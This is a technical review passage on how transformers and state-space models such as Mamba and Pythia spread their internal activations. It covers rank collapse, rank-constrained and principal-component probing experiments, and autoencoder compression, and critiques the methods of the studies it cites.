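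An individual model's score can depend heavily on the randomisation recipe. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.554 with Gaussian weights and 0.009 with Xavier weights, compared with 0.372 when trained. Hoang and colleagues initially randomised the SSMs' word embeddings under two of the three recipes but always kept the transformers' learned embeddings. They corrected this mismatch for Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B by running each with both kinds of embedding on two retrieval tasks. Mamba's output rank was between 2.3 and 7.8 times Pythia's in every combination of task, recipe and embedding. It was still higher when they subtracted the mean and used squared singular values, so a shared offset or the tail of small singular values doesn't fully explain the difference.

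The earlier experiment also kept some learned parameters, including the ones that set how fast the recurrence forgets. The contrast was even larger in small, untrained 24-layer models built from scratch, where the output rank was 0.91 for Mamba and between 0.16 and 0.27 for the transformer.

In transformers, theorists have studied this as rank collapse, in which the activations of all tokens become alike as depth increases. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) cites a proof that infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse when the model has skip connections, which carry each activation past the layer, and an argument that layer normalisation slows the collapse. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved that tokens cluster and drift towards consensus in a simplified attention model whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity. *Part 1*, a forum post that tests the theory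 on trained transformers, reports that most of it holds, but that a quantity the theory calls energy doesn't change steadily in one direction as predicted.

Random attention probably makes tokens alike because its scores are similar. Each token then receives roughly the average of everything before it, and late in a text those averages are nearly the same. Mamba's state decays, so each token receives information mostly from its recent neighbours, which differ from place to place.

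These results suggest that architecture explains part of the contrast. Untrained attention concentrates activations more than an untrained Mamba recurrence, and the trained models show the same difference in their middle layers. The link isn't proven, because effective rank is barely sensitive to a single dominant direction, and the directions that dominate an untrained transformer may be unrelated to the one that dominates a trained transformer.

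### When the geometry settles

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used checkpoints released by the Pythia developers to track the geometry of Pythia-1.4B throughout training. IsoScore and PC1 share moved steadily towards their final values and settled at about 25% of training, well after the neighbourhoods of individual tokens had come to match Mamba's. RankMe rose and then fell.

The early rise in RankMe fits the experiments with random weights. Pythia-1.4B has an output rank of 0.12 to 0.21 with random weights and 0.444 after training, so its outputs must spread into more directions at some point during training. Any change in RankMe after the first quarter must come mostly from the tail of the spectrum, because the measures that track its top have stopped changing by then.

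Bernas and colleagues would also expect early settling, since they argue that training imprints anisotropy while gradients are strongest. But early settling fits an explanation based on attention equally well. Mamba checkpoints would help to distinguish the two explanations. If Mamba developed a dominant direction early and then lost it, the cause would be something that training does to both architectures, and the next step would be to find what removes it in Mamba. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz didn't have Mamba checkpoints, so they could follow only the transformer.

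### What a recurrent state can pass on

Hoang and colleagues give two theoretical results for SSMs. One Mamba-2 head can pass at most a rank-$N$ signal from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block can be constructed that makes two tokens alike.

The limit follows from a factorisation. When token $t$ reads from the state of one Mamba-2 head, the weight it gives to an earlier token $j$ is

$$T_{t,j} = \Delta_j\,\langle c_t, b_j\rangle \prod_{u=j+1}^{t} a_u,$$

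where $b_j$ and $c_t$ are the vectors of length $N$ that write to the state and read from it, $\Delta_j$ is a step size, and each $a_u$ is a decay factor. Now cut the text after some token $m$, and consider only later tokens $t$ reading earlier tokens $j$. The product of decays splits at the cut into a part that depends only on $t$ and a part that depends only on $j$. Each weight is then the inner product of one vector for $t$ and one for $j$, both of length $N$, so the table of weights can't have a rank above $N$.

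Hoang and colleagues prove that attention has no such limit by placing $r$ keys at different points on a circle and giving each of $r$ later tokens a query that points at a different one of these keys. As the queries grow longer, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the matching key, and the table approaches an $r \times r$ identity matrix, for any $r$.

The proof concerns what attention weights could do, and untrained attention does nearly the opposite. The limit on Mamba-2 applies only to the mixing weights of one head with the coefficients held fixed, not to the activations. For a whole block, Hoang and colleagues bound the number of independent ways in which earlier tokens can influence later ones. Mamba2Attn has 80 heads of width 64 and $N = 128$, so the state contributes $80 \times 128 \times 64 = 655{,}360$ to that bound. The activations' effective ranks can't exceed 2,000, so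 the bound is far too high to constrain them. The limit also can't explain the wide spread in Mamba's middle layers, because a bottleneck would leave fewer directions in use.

Yang and colleagues use a similar argument to rank the architectures in image models. They compare the tables of mixing weights for softmax attention, Mamba and linear attention, which omits the softmax. Their bound for Mamba is $N$ times the rank of the table of decay products. They rank Mamba above linear attention because they treat that table as learnable and so potentially of high rank. But they use one decay factor per token, as in Mamba-2, so the table has rank 1 across any cut, by the same factorisation. They give 64 as a typical size for both $N$ and the width of a linear attention head, which makes the two bounds equal, so the argument doesn't separate Mamba from linear attention.

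In the constructed block, each pass subtracts $\eta f(\xi)$ from the contrast $\xi$ between the two tokens. Near zero, $f(\xi)$ is approximately $J\xi$, with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} d_1 & 0 \\ 0 & d_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \kappa + 1 & 0 \\ a\kappa & \kappa + 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are positive scale factors, $a$ is the decay, and $\kappa$ is the strength with which the state writes and reads. Each pass multiplies the contrast by $I - \eta J$. If $0 < \eta < 2/\max_i J_{ii}$, both eigenvalues of $I - \eta J$ have magnitude below 1, so a small enough contrast shrinks towards zero. The change from one update to the next is of order $\eta^2$, so the path through the layers stays smooth.

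The contrast shrinks because Hoang and colleagues chose an output projection that subtracts it, not because of the recurrence. In $\kappa + 1$, the $\kappa$ comes from the state and the 1 from a direct path that carries each token past the state, so the contrast still shrinks when $\kappa = 0$ and the state contributes nothing. A feed-forward layer in a transformer could do the same, so the example gives no reason to expect Mamba-2 blocks to make tokens more alike than transformer layers do.

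The shrinkage also has to add up over a limited number of layers. Reducing a difference between tokens tenfold over 64 blocks takes a loss of about 3.5% per block. A loss this small could be missed in any one block, but it is easy to measure in a trained model by comparing the distances between tokens before and after each block's update.

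## Probing with a limited number of directions

Activations can spread across a thousand directions while any one concept occupies only a few of them. To find how few, a researcher can train a linear probe restricted to a small, fixed number of directions and measure its accuracy. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use this method to support their claim that SSMs and transformers store facts in the same number of directions.

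### How the probe works

For $m$ classes, an ordinary linear probe has a $d \times m$ weight matrix $W$ and predicts the class with the highest score in $W^\top x + b$. A rank-constrained probe replaces $W$ with a product of two thinner matrices:

$$W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times m}.$$

The probe first reduces the activation to $r$ numbers, $A^\top x$, and then uses $B$ to combine them into $m$ scores. Any component of the activation orthogonal to the columns of $A$ has no effect on the scores. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ together to predict the labels, so the directions it finds need not be principal components.

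For 2,048-dimensional activations, 50 classes and $r = 8$, $A$ has 16,384 weights and $B$ has 400, for a total of 16,784. The unrestricted probe has 102,400 weights.

Gradient descent can't search for the smallest sufficient rank $r$ because rank is an integer. Researchers therefore train a separate probe at each of several ranks and plot accuracy on held-out examples against rank. The rank at which the curve levels off is the number of directions the probe needs for that concept.

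A linear probe that distinguishes $K$ classes needs at most $K-1$ directions, whatever the model. For example, a probe that distinguishes six continents needs at most five. The prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest. The corresponding differences between weight vectors, $w_j - w_K$, span at most $K-1$ directions. Hoang and colleagues prove that projecting the activations onto those directions leaves every prediction unchanged.

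A probe can separate any number of classes with one direction if the activations within each class are tightly packed. Suppose each class $j$ sits at its own point $t_j$ along a line. A probe that reads the position $t$ and gives class $j$ the score $2t_j t - t_j^2$ always picks the class with the nearest point. More directions help when the classes are scattered enough to overlap along a single line. The rank a concept needs therefore depends on how far apart its classes are compared with the scatter within them, as well as on how many classes there are.

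### Counting directions in BERT and ELMo

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used the same factorisation to limit how much a probe could memorise. The paper trained probes on the first layer of ELMo to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. A rank-10 linear probe reached 97.0% accuracy, against 97.2% for an unrestricted one.

Hewitt and Liang devised a control task to measure how much of this accuracy came from memorising words. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't predict the tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. The unrestricted linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points, and the rank-10 probe scored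 64.0%, a selectivity of 33.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task.

*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) measures how many dimensions of a model's representations a probe needs for a linguistic task. Hernandez and Andreas trained a projection to $r$ dimensions together with a small neural network that classified the result. They tried every rank from 1 to 32 and then doubled it, and reported the smallest rank that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. The tasks were to predict a word's part of speech, the type of grammatical relation between two linked words, and which word in the sentence each word depends on. The table gives the number of dimensions for the real task and, after the slash, for its control.

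| Activations | Part of speech | Relation type | Word it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 (1,024 wide) | 5 / 256 | 3 / 512 | 13 / 17 |
| BERT, layer 1 (768 wide) | 5 / 128 | 6 / 256 | 17 / 9 |
| BERT, layer 12 (768 wide) | 10 / 256 | 6 / 24 | 20 / 11 |

Part of speech and relation type needed at most 10 dimensions at every layer of both models, and the harder dependency task needed at most 21. Most controls needed far more, but the control for the dependency task did not, which Hernandez and Andreas attribute to its having only three possible labels. At layer 1, part of speech took 14 dimensions in an untrained BERT, compared with 5 in the trained model, and accuracy was lower.

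These counts are easy to overinterpret. Five points is a generous tolerance when accuracy is high. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe of rank 5 reached 94% on part of speech, against 97% with no rank limit, so it made twice as many errors. The count is also relative to the best accuracy available, which may be low. The control for relation type at BERT's last layer needs 24 dimensions, but the probe gets only 20% of the labels right.

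Even a probe limited to five directions can depend on many neurons, because each direction can combine hundreds of coordinates. Hernandez and Andreas removed BERT's coordinates one at a time and could keep part-of-speech accuracy with 512 of the 768. Every set they found included more than half of the coordinates, but they removed coordinates greedily, so smaller sets may exist.

Their probe also isn't linear, because it applies a neural network after the projection. If the activations along one direction have one class at both ends and another in the middle, a neural network can separate the classes but a linear probe can't. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite this method but use a purely linear probe, so their counts of directions aren't directly comparable with those for BERT and ELMo.

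### Stretching the cloud leaves the rank alone

Stretching activations along one direction does not change what a linear probe can do. If a transformer's activations are stretched this way and Mamba's are not, that difference alone does not mean a probe needs a different number of directions in each.

Take activations $x$ and transform them all by $x' = Mx + c$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix and $c$ any offset. For a probe with weights $W = AB$ and bias $b$, define new weights and a new bias:

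$$W' = (M^{-1})^\top W, \qquad b' = b - W'^\top c.$$

The new probe gives the transformed activations the same scores as the old probe gave the originals:

$$W'^\top x' + b' = W^\top M^{-1}(Mx + c) + b - W^\top M^{-1}c = W^\top x + b.$$

The rank of $W'$ is also no higher, because $W' = \big((M^{-1})^\top A\big)B$ still passes through $r$ directions. The same argument applies in reverse with $M^{-1}$, so any rank-$r$ probe on one set of activations has an exact equivalent on the other. The best possible accuracy at each rank is therefore the same for both sets. This also holds for Hernandez and Andreas's probe, since its learned projection can absorb $M$.

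An invertible linear transformation $M$ can change anisotropy by any amount. It turns a covariance $\Sigma$ into $M \Sigma M^\top$, and a suitable $M$ turns any invertible covariance into any other. For example, stretching one axis of a perfectly isotropic cloud in 2,048 dimensions by a factor of 45.2 raises the PC1 share from 0.05% to 50% and lowers IsoScore from 1 to about 0.0015. A probe that used that axis gives the same output if its weight there is divided by 45.2.

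Unequal spread and equal probe rank are therefore compatible. The difference in anisotropy alone gave no reason to expect different ranks, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call the match between the architectures surprising, given how different their geometries are. Equal ranks would follow automatically if Mamba's activations were an invertible linear transformation of Pythia's, but two separately trained networks need not be related in that way, so whether they need the same rank has to be tested. For example, three classes might be well separated along a line in one model, while in another they might sit at the corners of a triangle with so much scatter that any single line mixes them. A linear probe's accuracy would level off at rank 1 in the first model and rank 2 in the second, and no stretching would turn one arrangement into the other.

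### How training can break the equivalence

The proof concerns the best probe that exists, which may not be the one that training finds in an experiment. Suppose a researcher trains an unrestricted linear probe by plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. If a class's score on an example $x$ is off by $e$, the update changes that class's weights by $-\eta e x$, which changes its score for another activation $\tilde{x}$ by $-\eta e\,(x \cdot \tilde{x})$. Each direction contributes to that product in proportion to its variance, so a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation of another contributes a hundredth as much, and the probe learns to read it about a hundred times more slowly.

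Gradient descent learns slowly along directions with little variance, and a larger step size doesn't solve this because training becomes unstable along the direction with the most variance. In a transformer with one dominant direction, a probe that trains only briefly may therefore do badly on a concept that lies elsewhere, even if the concept is perfectly readable. Adam, the optimiser most researchers use, adjusts the step for each coordinate separately, so it compensates much better for one stretched coordinate than for a stretched direction that runs across all of them. Penalties on large weights also make such concepts harder to learn, since reading a direction with little variance takes large weights.

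Too few examples cause a different problem. If 2,048 training activations are linearly independent, a researcher can choose a single direction that projects each one to any desired position on a line. Even a rank-1 probe could therefore memorise all the labels, including random ones. Many probes would fit such a training set perfectly, and training tends to reach one with small weights. Which probe it reaches, and how accurate that probe is on new examples, depend on how the activations are scaled.

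Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained their probes for five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, and don't mention rescaling the activations first. Hoang and colleagues trained on standardised activations for up to 150 passes at 0.005, and kept the weights that did best on a validation set. Five passes may be enough, but Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't report whether accuracy had stopped improving. Undertrained probes would probably put the transformer at a disadvantage, so it could be slightly better than the close match suggests. A researcher could check by whitening each model's activations, which rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, and training until accuracy stops rising. If the gap between the two models' curves widened, the original match would be partly due to short training.

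### The result on facts from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia sentences in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's study come from LAMA T-REx, a dataset that pairs them with Wikidata entries. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as *The Simpsons*, genre and sitcom. The dataset covers 41 relations, including occupation, continent and official language. For each relation and layer, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes of several ranks to predict the object from the activation at its last token. They used at most 10,000 examples, 80% for training and 20% for evaluation.

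The two architectures had closely matched accuracy at each rank and every layer. In separate tests, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz either removed the top principal components or kept only those. These tests have to be interpreted differently, because stretching the cloud of activations changes which components rank highest.

The published curves are averages over relations, which makes it easier for the Mamba and Pythia curves to match. Relations with few possible objects can't need many directions, whatever the model. If Mamba needed more directions for occupations and Pythia needed more for genres, an average could hide both differences. It would be more informative to report the rank at which accuracy levels off for each relation, along with its number of classes.

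### Reading the word instead of the fact

The more serious difficulty is that the probe reads the activation at the last token of the word it has to identify. The input embedding alone would usually be enough to identify a word such as "sitcom". Both architectures add their updates to that embedding, so a trace of the word's identity is likely to survive through many layers.

One of the sample sentences for the occupation relation begins "That astronaut, Dumitru Prunariu". Both models process text from left to right, so the activation at "astronaut" can't encode that Prunariu is an astronaut, because his name comes later. A probe on that activation could still give the right answer by detecting the word "astronaut".

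Word identity can account for much of a probe's accuracy even when the label isn't the word itself. Hewitt and Liang ran linear part-of-speech probes on an untrained network placed over ELMo's word embeddings and got 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's trained first layer. Selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 26.0 on the first layer. On ELMo's second layer, accuracy was 96.6% and selectivity was 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes could use word identity more easily in the first layer than in the second, so the first layer's slightly higher accuracy need not mean that it represents grammar better.

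Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report no control task, but the usual kind, which gives each word a fixed random label, would not help much here. In the T-REx task each object word already has a fixed label, so shuffling the labels among the words only renames the classes. A probe would reach about the same accuracy at the same rank, and selectivity would be close to zero. The match would not be exact, because some objects have several tokens or share their last token with others.

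Some researchers also criticise control tasks in general. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task, so the best model for the control simply memorises labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one, although its other tests indicated that the method was selective. It questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the activations may also help. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations, which they say avoids the tuning that selectivity requires. Researchers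 still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

For T-REx, a better baseline would be the same probe on each model's input embeddings, before any layer has processed the context. If the accuracy curves there looked like those in the middle layers, the experiment would be measuring how the two models carry a word forward. It would be stronger still to save the activation just before the object begins, using only sentences in which the subject comes first. The model would then have seen "*The Simpsons* is the longest-running American" but not "sitcom", so the probe could recover the answer only from what the model had inferred or recalled. Accuracy would fall, and it is unclear whether the two architectures would still need similar ranks.

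Repeated facts may also inflate the scores. T-REx can contain several sentences for one fact. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz kept one sentence per unique fact when they compared the shapes of the two models' activations, but they don't report doing so for the probes. If sentences about the same fact fall on both sides of the split, a probe can do well on the held-out part by recognising a subject it saw in training. This would affect both models, so it is unlikely to have created the match by itself, but it could push both scores close to the maximum, where real differences are hard to see. Putting all sentences about a subject on the same side of the split would avoid this problem.

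The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about facts. The identity of a word in its sentence can be read linearly from about the same number of directions in both architectures. This still tells us something about their geometry, since Mamba and Pythia could have differed.

### Where probes do find a difference

Hoang and colleagues used a key-value retrieval task, in which the prompt lists 35 pairs of randomly generated identifiers and then asks for the value that belongs to one of the keys. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and predicts where in the list the requested pair was, out of 11 possible positions. Every prompt ends with the same words, so the probe can succeed only if the model has matched the key with an earlier part of the text and carried some information about its position forward.

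Probe accuracy differed widely between architectures. In the first task, where chance was 9.1%, probes at each model's best layer averaged 94.2% for five transformers, 65.0% for nine SSMs and 99.0% for six hybrids. In the closest matched pair, accuracy was 99.3% for Pythia-1.4B and 59.0% for Mamba-1.4B. In the second task, the probe had to identify which of 13 documents contained the answer to a question. The answer could be in seven of the 13 positions, so chance was 14.3%. Probes averaged 68.2% for transformers, 43.1% for SSMs and 60.1% for hybrids.

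Most of the gap comes from items in the middle of the text. All three families averaged over 90% accuracy for key-value pairs at the end of the list. In the middle, SSMs fell to 40.7%, while transformers reached 88.2% and hybrids 98.2%. With documents, SSMs' accuracy in the middle was 15.2%, barely above chance. A fixed-size state that holds recent items well and loses older ones would produce roughly this pattern, but the probes don't establish the cause. This explanation also wouldn't account for any recovery in SSMs towards the start of the list, and averaging over families with different recurrences could hide several patterns.

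The design guards against several problems in the T-REx experiment. Hoang and colleagues kept all the prompts made from one table, or one question, on the same side of the split. This matters most for the documents, where 18,872 prompts come from 337 questions, or 56 prompts per question. They repeated the training with five random seeds and also trained probes on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probes never averaged more than 9.9% on key-value retrieval or 15.1% on documents at any layer, so the method doesn't produce high scores by itself.

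Models that spread their activations more widely are not better at this task. The table lists each model's average rank retention across the seven datasets next to its probe accuracy.

| Model | Class | Rank retention | Best layer, key-value accuracy | Final layer, key-value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Transformer | 93.3% | 99.3% | 82.8% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | SSM | 93.1% | 45.1% | 43.3% |
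| RWKV-7-1.5B | SSM | 62.8% | 85.4% | 57.5% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | SSM | 36.0% | 79.8% | 55.1% |
| Mamba-1.4B | SSM | 35.4% | 59.0% | 44.9% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Hybrid | 28.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Falcon-H1-1.5B | Hybrid | 15.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

DeltaNet keeps nearly all of its spread and has the lowest peak accuracy of the 21 models, while Falcon-H1 keeps the least spread and has nearly perfect accuracy. Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B offer a closer comparison because they have the same nominal size and training data. On key-value prompts, they retain similar shares of their peak rank (10.0% and 11.7%), but final-layer probes score 55.1% on Mamba2 and 90.8% on Mamba2Attn. Mamba2Attn's six attention blocks make the position easier to read without widening the spread at the output.

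The relationship between effective rank and probe accuracy is less clear within a single model. Hoang and colleagues correlated the two across layers. For key-value retrieval, the correlation was positive in all six transformers (0.31 to 0.85), but in only six of nine SSMs and three of six hybrids. For the documents, it was positive in 18 of the 21 models. Layers with more spread therefore often have higher probe accuracy, but both may simply vary with depth. Hoang and colleagues also measured the geometry on 2,000-token passages but used complete prompts for the probes.

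The weak link between spread and accuracy makes sense because the two are measured on different sets of activations. Effective rank describes how the activations of tokens within one text differ from one another. The probe uses the activation of a single token from each of many texts and, with 11 classes, depends on at most ten directions. A model could keep all of a text's activations in a narrow region and still shift the last token's activation along those directions according to the answer.

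Hoang and colleagues' location probes measure a difference in how much information a linear probe can extract, while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compare how accuracy depends on the number of directions. The location probes can already use every direction, so allowing more can't close the gap for SSMs, though a longer-trained or nonlinear probe might. Hoang and colleagues didn't test lower ranks, but probes of rank 1 to 10 on the same prompts would show whether SSMs also need more directions for the positions they do encode, in a task where the probe can't get the answer from word identity.

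## Removing or compressing directions to see what is lost

A rank-constrained probe learns which directions to use, so its results don't show whether those directions include the one that dominates a transformer's variance. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran two tests relevant to this question. In the first, they either removed the highest-variance directions or kept only those, then retrained a probe on what remained. In the second, they compressed activations with an autoencoder and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

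### Removing and keeping principal components

Let the columns of $V_k$ be the top $k$ principal components of a set of activations with mean $\mu$. Removing these components, or keeping only them, turns an activation $x$ into

$$x_{\text{removed}} = x - V_k V_k^\top (x - \mu), \qquad x_{\text{kept}} = \mu + V_k V_k^\top (x - \mu).$$

A researcher applies one of these to every activation, trains a new probe, and plots its accuracy against $k$.

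Suppose activations vary along two axes. True and false sentences are equally common, and the first coordinate is +1 for true ones and −1 for false ones, so its variance is 1. The second coordinate tracks an irrelevant property, such as sentence length, and has a variance of 900. PC1 runs along the irrelevant axis and holds $900/901$ of the variance, or 99.9%. Removing PC1 does not reduce a probe's accuracy, because the remaining coordinate separates the classes perfectly. Keeping only PC1 leaves the probe at chance. If the variances were swapped, removing PC1 would leave the probe at chance, and keeping only PC1 would preserve perfect accuracy.

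Different components have uncorrelated coordinates. For a linear probe fitted by least squares, the fraction of the label's variance that the probe can explain is therefore a simple sum,

$$R^2 = \sum_i \rho_i^2,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the label and the coordinate along component $i$. Removing component $i$ lowers $R^2$ by $\rho_i^2$, however large or small that component's variance is.

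This test removes components in order of variance. Unlike rank-constrained probes, it could therefore have given different results for Pythia and Mamba even if one model's activations were a linear transformation of the other's.

### Which dominant direction the test removed

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran this test on the T-REx sentences from their probing experiment. Accuracy fell at similar rates in the two architectures, both as they removed more components and when they kept only the top $k$. They conclude that the transformer's dominant directions "do not serve as the primary axes for factual knowledge".

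The curves support the weaker claim that the top components hold about as much of the fact in a transformer as in Mamba. Accuracy fell in both, so those components held some information about the fact.

The test also may not have removed the right direction. The transformer's dominant direction appeared across half a million tokens of ordinary web text, but Ben-Artzy and Schwartz computed the components for this test separately for each relation. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, drew the same distinction for word vectors. An earlier method removed the top direction of the sentence vectors in each dataset, and they pointed out that this direction captures what the sentences in that dataset have in common, such as being news. They instead used directions computed over the whole vocabulary.

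Within one relation, the top components may separate the answers. Suppose the relation "continent" has six answer words. Their activations form six clusters, whose centres span at most five directions. If the clusters are far apart compared with the scatter inside them, those five directions are the top five components, and removing them deletes the label in any model. Both architectures would then lose accuracy at similar rates because of how the test set is built, regardless of what PC1 of ordinary text contains.

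The direction that dominates ordinary text may also vary little among these activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 holds 96% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-1.4B on Wikipedia text, which they attribute to massive activations. In that model, 2.9% of tokens had very large activations, roughly two in each text of about 70 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cut PC1's share from 97% to 3%, though in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. An answer seldom opens a text, so most of the T-REx activations probably lack these extreme values, in which case the test removed some other direction.

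PC1's share also depends on the layer and the tokens measured. At Pythia-1.4B's last block it was 11%. For the smaller Pythia-70M, Delisle and Tan report 82% in the middle layer, which means the participation ratio is at most 1.5. But Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured ratios between 41 and 113 at every layer of the same model, also on Wikipedia text. Delisle and Tan gave the model short paragraphs and kept the first token of each. Quemy sampled positions from 100,000 tokens, and if the model read them in long stretches, the sample would contain few first tokens. That could explain the gap, but neither study tested it.

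A more direct test would be to compute PC1 on ordinary text, remove that direction from the T-REx activations, and retrain the probe. Removing a random direction instead would provide the comparison.

### Evidence from other models

Mu and Viswanath took 300-dimensional word vectors that ignore context, subtracted their mean, and removed the top two or three principal components. Word-similarity scores improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. The first two components largely tracked word frequency. The scores use cosine similarity, which sums products over all directions, so a few directions with large values can dominate the result. A trained classifier could learn to ignore those directions, so a gain in cosine scores may not carry over to probes. However, neural text classifiers also improved in 34 of 40 cases.

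Low-variance directions can hold information that a probe reads easily. *Fresh in memory* (2025) studied a model fine-tuned on two datasets in sequence. A linear probe could tell from the activations which dataset was more recent, even though the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components. Those components together held less than 13% of the variance, so the plot left out most of it.

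High-variance directions can hold a concept too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the share of variance along the direction that a probe uses to detect true statements, which ranged from 0.5% to 29% across eight tasks at the same layer. In two tasks, the truth direction carried more variance than any direction perpendicular to it. In the other six, some perpendicular direction carried more, in one case 57 times as much. Whether a concept lies on a high-variance direction therefore depends on which sentences the researcher collects, which is another reason to be careful with components computed within a relation.

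The strongest evidence that dominant directions can hold task information comes from fine-tuned models. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight transformers on five yes-or-no language tasks, then tried to solve each task with a threshold on the single coordinate with the highest variance. GPT-2 averaged 79.7% accuracy this way, compared with 81.9% for the whole model. The averages fell further for BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and for Pythia-70M, from 76.2% to 65.8%. Pythia-410M scored 91.4% both ways on one question-answering task, but fell from 71.9% to 47.7% on another of the five tasks.

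Fine-tuning makes these results harder to apply to the T-REx question. It pushes the two classes apart, which adds variance along the directions that separate them, so the label may partly explain why the coordinate varies so much. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest outlier coordinates in GPT-2 were already present before fine-tuning. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz studied models without fine-tuning, where nothing has pushed the answers to one relation apart in this way.

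*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that probes on the first 64 components do about as well as probes on the full activations. The type of probe may explain part of this. A difference-of-means probe scores an activation by its dot product with $\delta$, the difference between the two class averages. Component $i$ adds $\delta_i^2$ to the gap between the classes' average scores. With equally common classes, the total variance $\lambda_i$ along the component is at least $\delta_i^2/4$, so the component adds at most $4\lambda_i$ to the gap. A component with little variance therefore hardly affects this kind of probe, whatever information it holds. The study then used the same 64 components for logistic and hinge probes because later components explain little variance. But these probes can give large weights to low-variance directions, so low variance alone doesn't justify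 leaving out the later components.

### Removing directions from a running model

A researcher can also delete a direction inside the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how the predictions change. Quemy did this at the final layer of GPT-2 small, where two directions hold 90% of the variance. Deleting the variation along both while keeping the mean did no harm, but keeping only the top 32 components raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found the same pattern at an earlier point in GPT-2, where keeping only eight dimensions, with about 95% of the variance, gave a perplexity of 3,441.

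That paper explains the pattern by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. It reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across GPT-2's 768 dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be exactly as concentrated as variance. Quemy's measurements fit the pattern better. Quemy added small vectors of equal length to GPT-2's final activations in different directions. Steps along the top eight variance directions changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.12, random directions by 0.56, and the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive by 6.0. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)

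The effect of deleting a coordinate depends heavily on whether its mean is kept. A coordinate with a massive activation can have a large, nearly constant value that later layers rely on. Setting it to zero removes that constant along with the variation, which earlier work found severely damages the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that ablating the last layer's outlier coordinates made predictions much worse, while ablating the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. Keeping only the outliers made the models predict a small set of very common words such as "the" and "and". This keep-only test set the other coordinates to zero, so the ablation probably zeroed the outliers too, and part of the damage may come from losing their means.

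Even when the mean is kept, the dominant direction (PC1) can matter in the middle of a network. Delisle and Tan replaced activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each one from a few learned features. They then removed the PC1 component from the contributions of the features most aligned with PC1. Perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.8 in Pythia-1.4B, 2.3 in GPT-2 and 450 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The GPT-2 increase came from a deletion at the middle layer, whereas Quemy's deletion at the final layer was harmless. This is probably because where later layers attend depends on massive activations, and no attention follows the final layer.

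*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case study in which deleting the top component at layer 12 made a model's answer lose its usual format. Deleting the top three made the model discuss each option in turn. As a case study of a model's responses, this is weak evidence about components in general.

In pretrained transformers, the evidence links dominant directions mostly to word frequency, output format and the control of attention. The results don't show that these directions have no function. Bernas and colleagues warn that if syntax and frequency drive the dominant directions, a plot of the top components may show syntax and frequency instead of meaning.

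### Squeezing activations through a bottleneck

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also measured how far they could compress activations before the model's predictions suffered. For each layer, they trained autoencoders that reduce an activation to $r$ numbers and rebuild it from them. Training consisted of one pass through about four million tokens of web text and minimised the squared error. They then replaced one token's activation with its rebuilt version and let the remaining layers run. They compared the original next-token probabilities $p$ with the new ones $q$:

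$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the replacement changes nothing.

At each $r$, the damage varied similarly across the layers of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. From $r = 64$ to $r = 512$, the Pearson correlation between the two curves rose from 0.857 to 0.911, and the concordance coefficient rose from 0.638 to 0.830. These figures exclude Mamba's final layer, where compression did far more damage. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the two architectures have tightly matched capacity.

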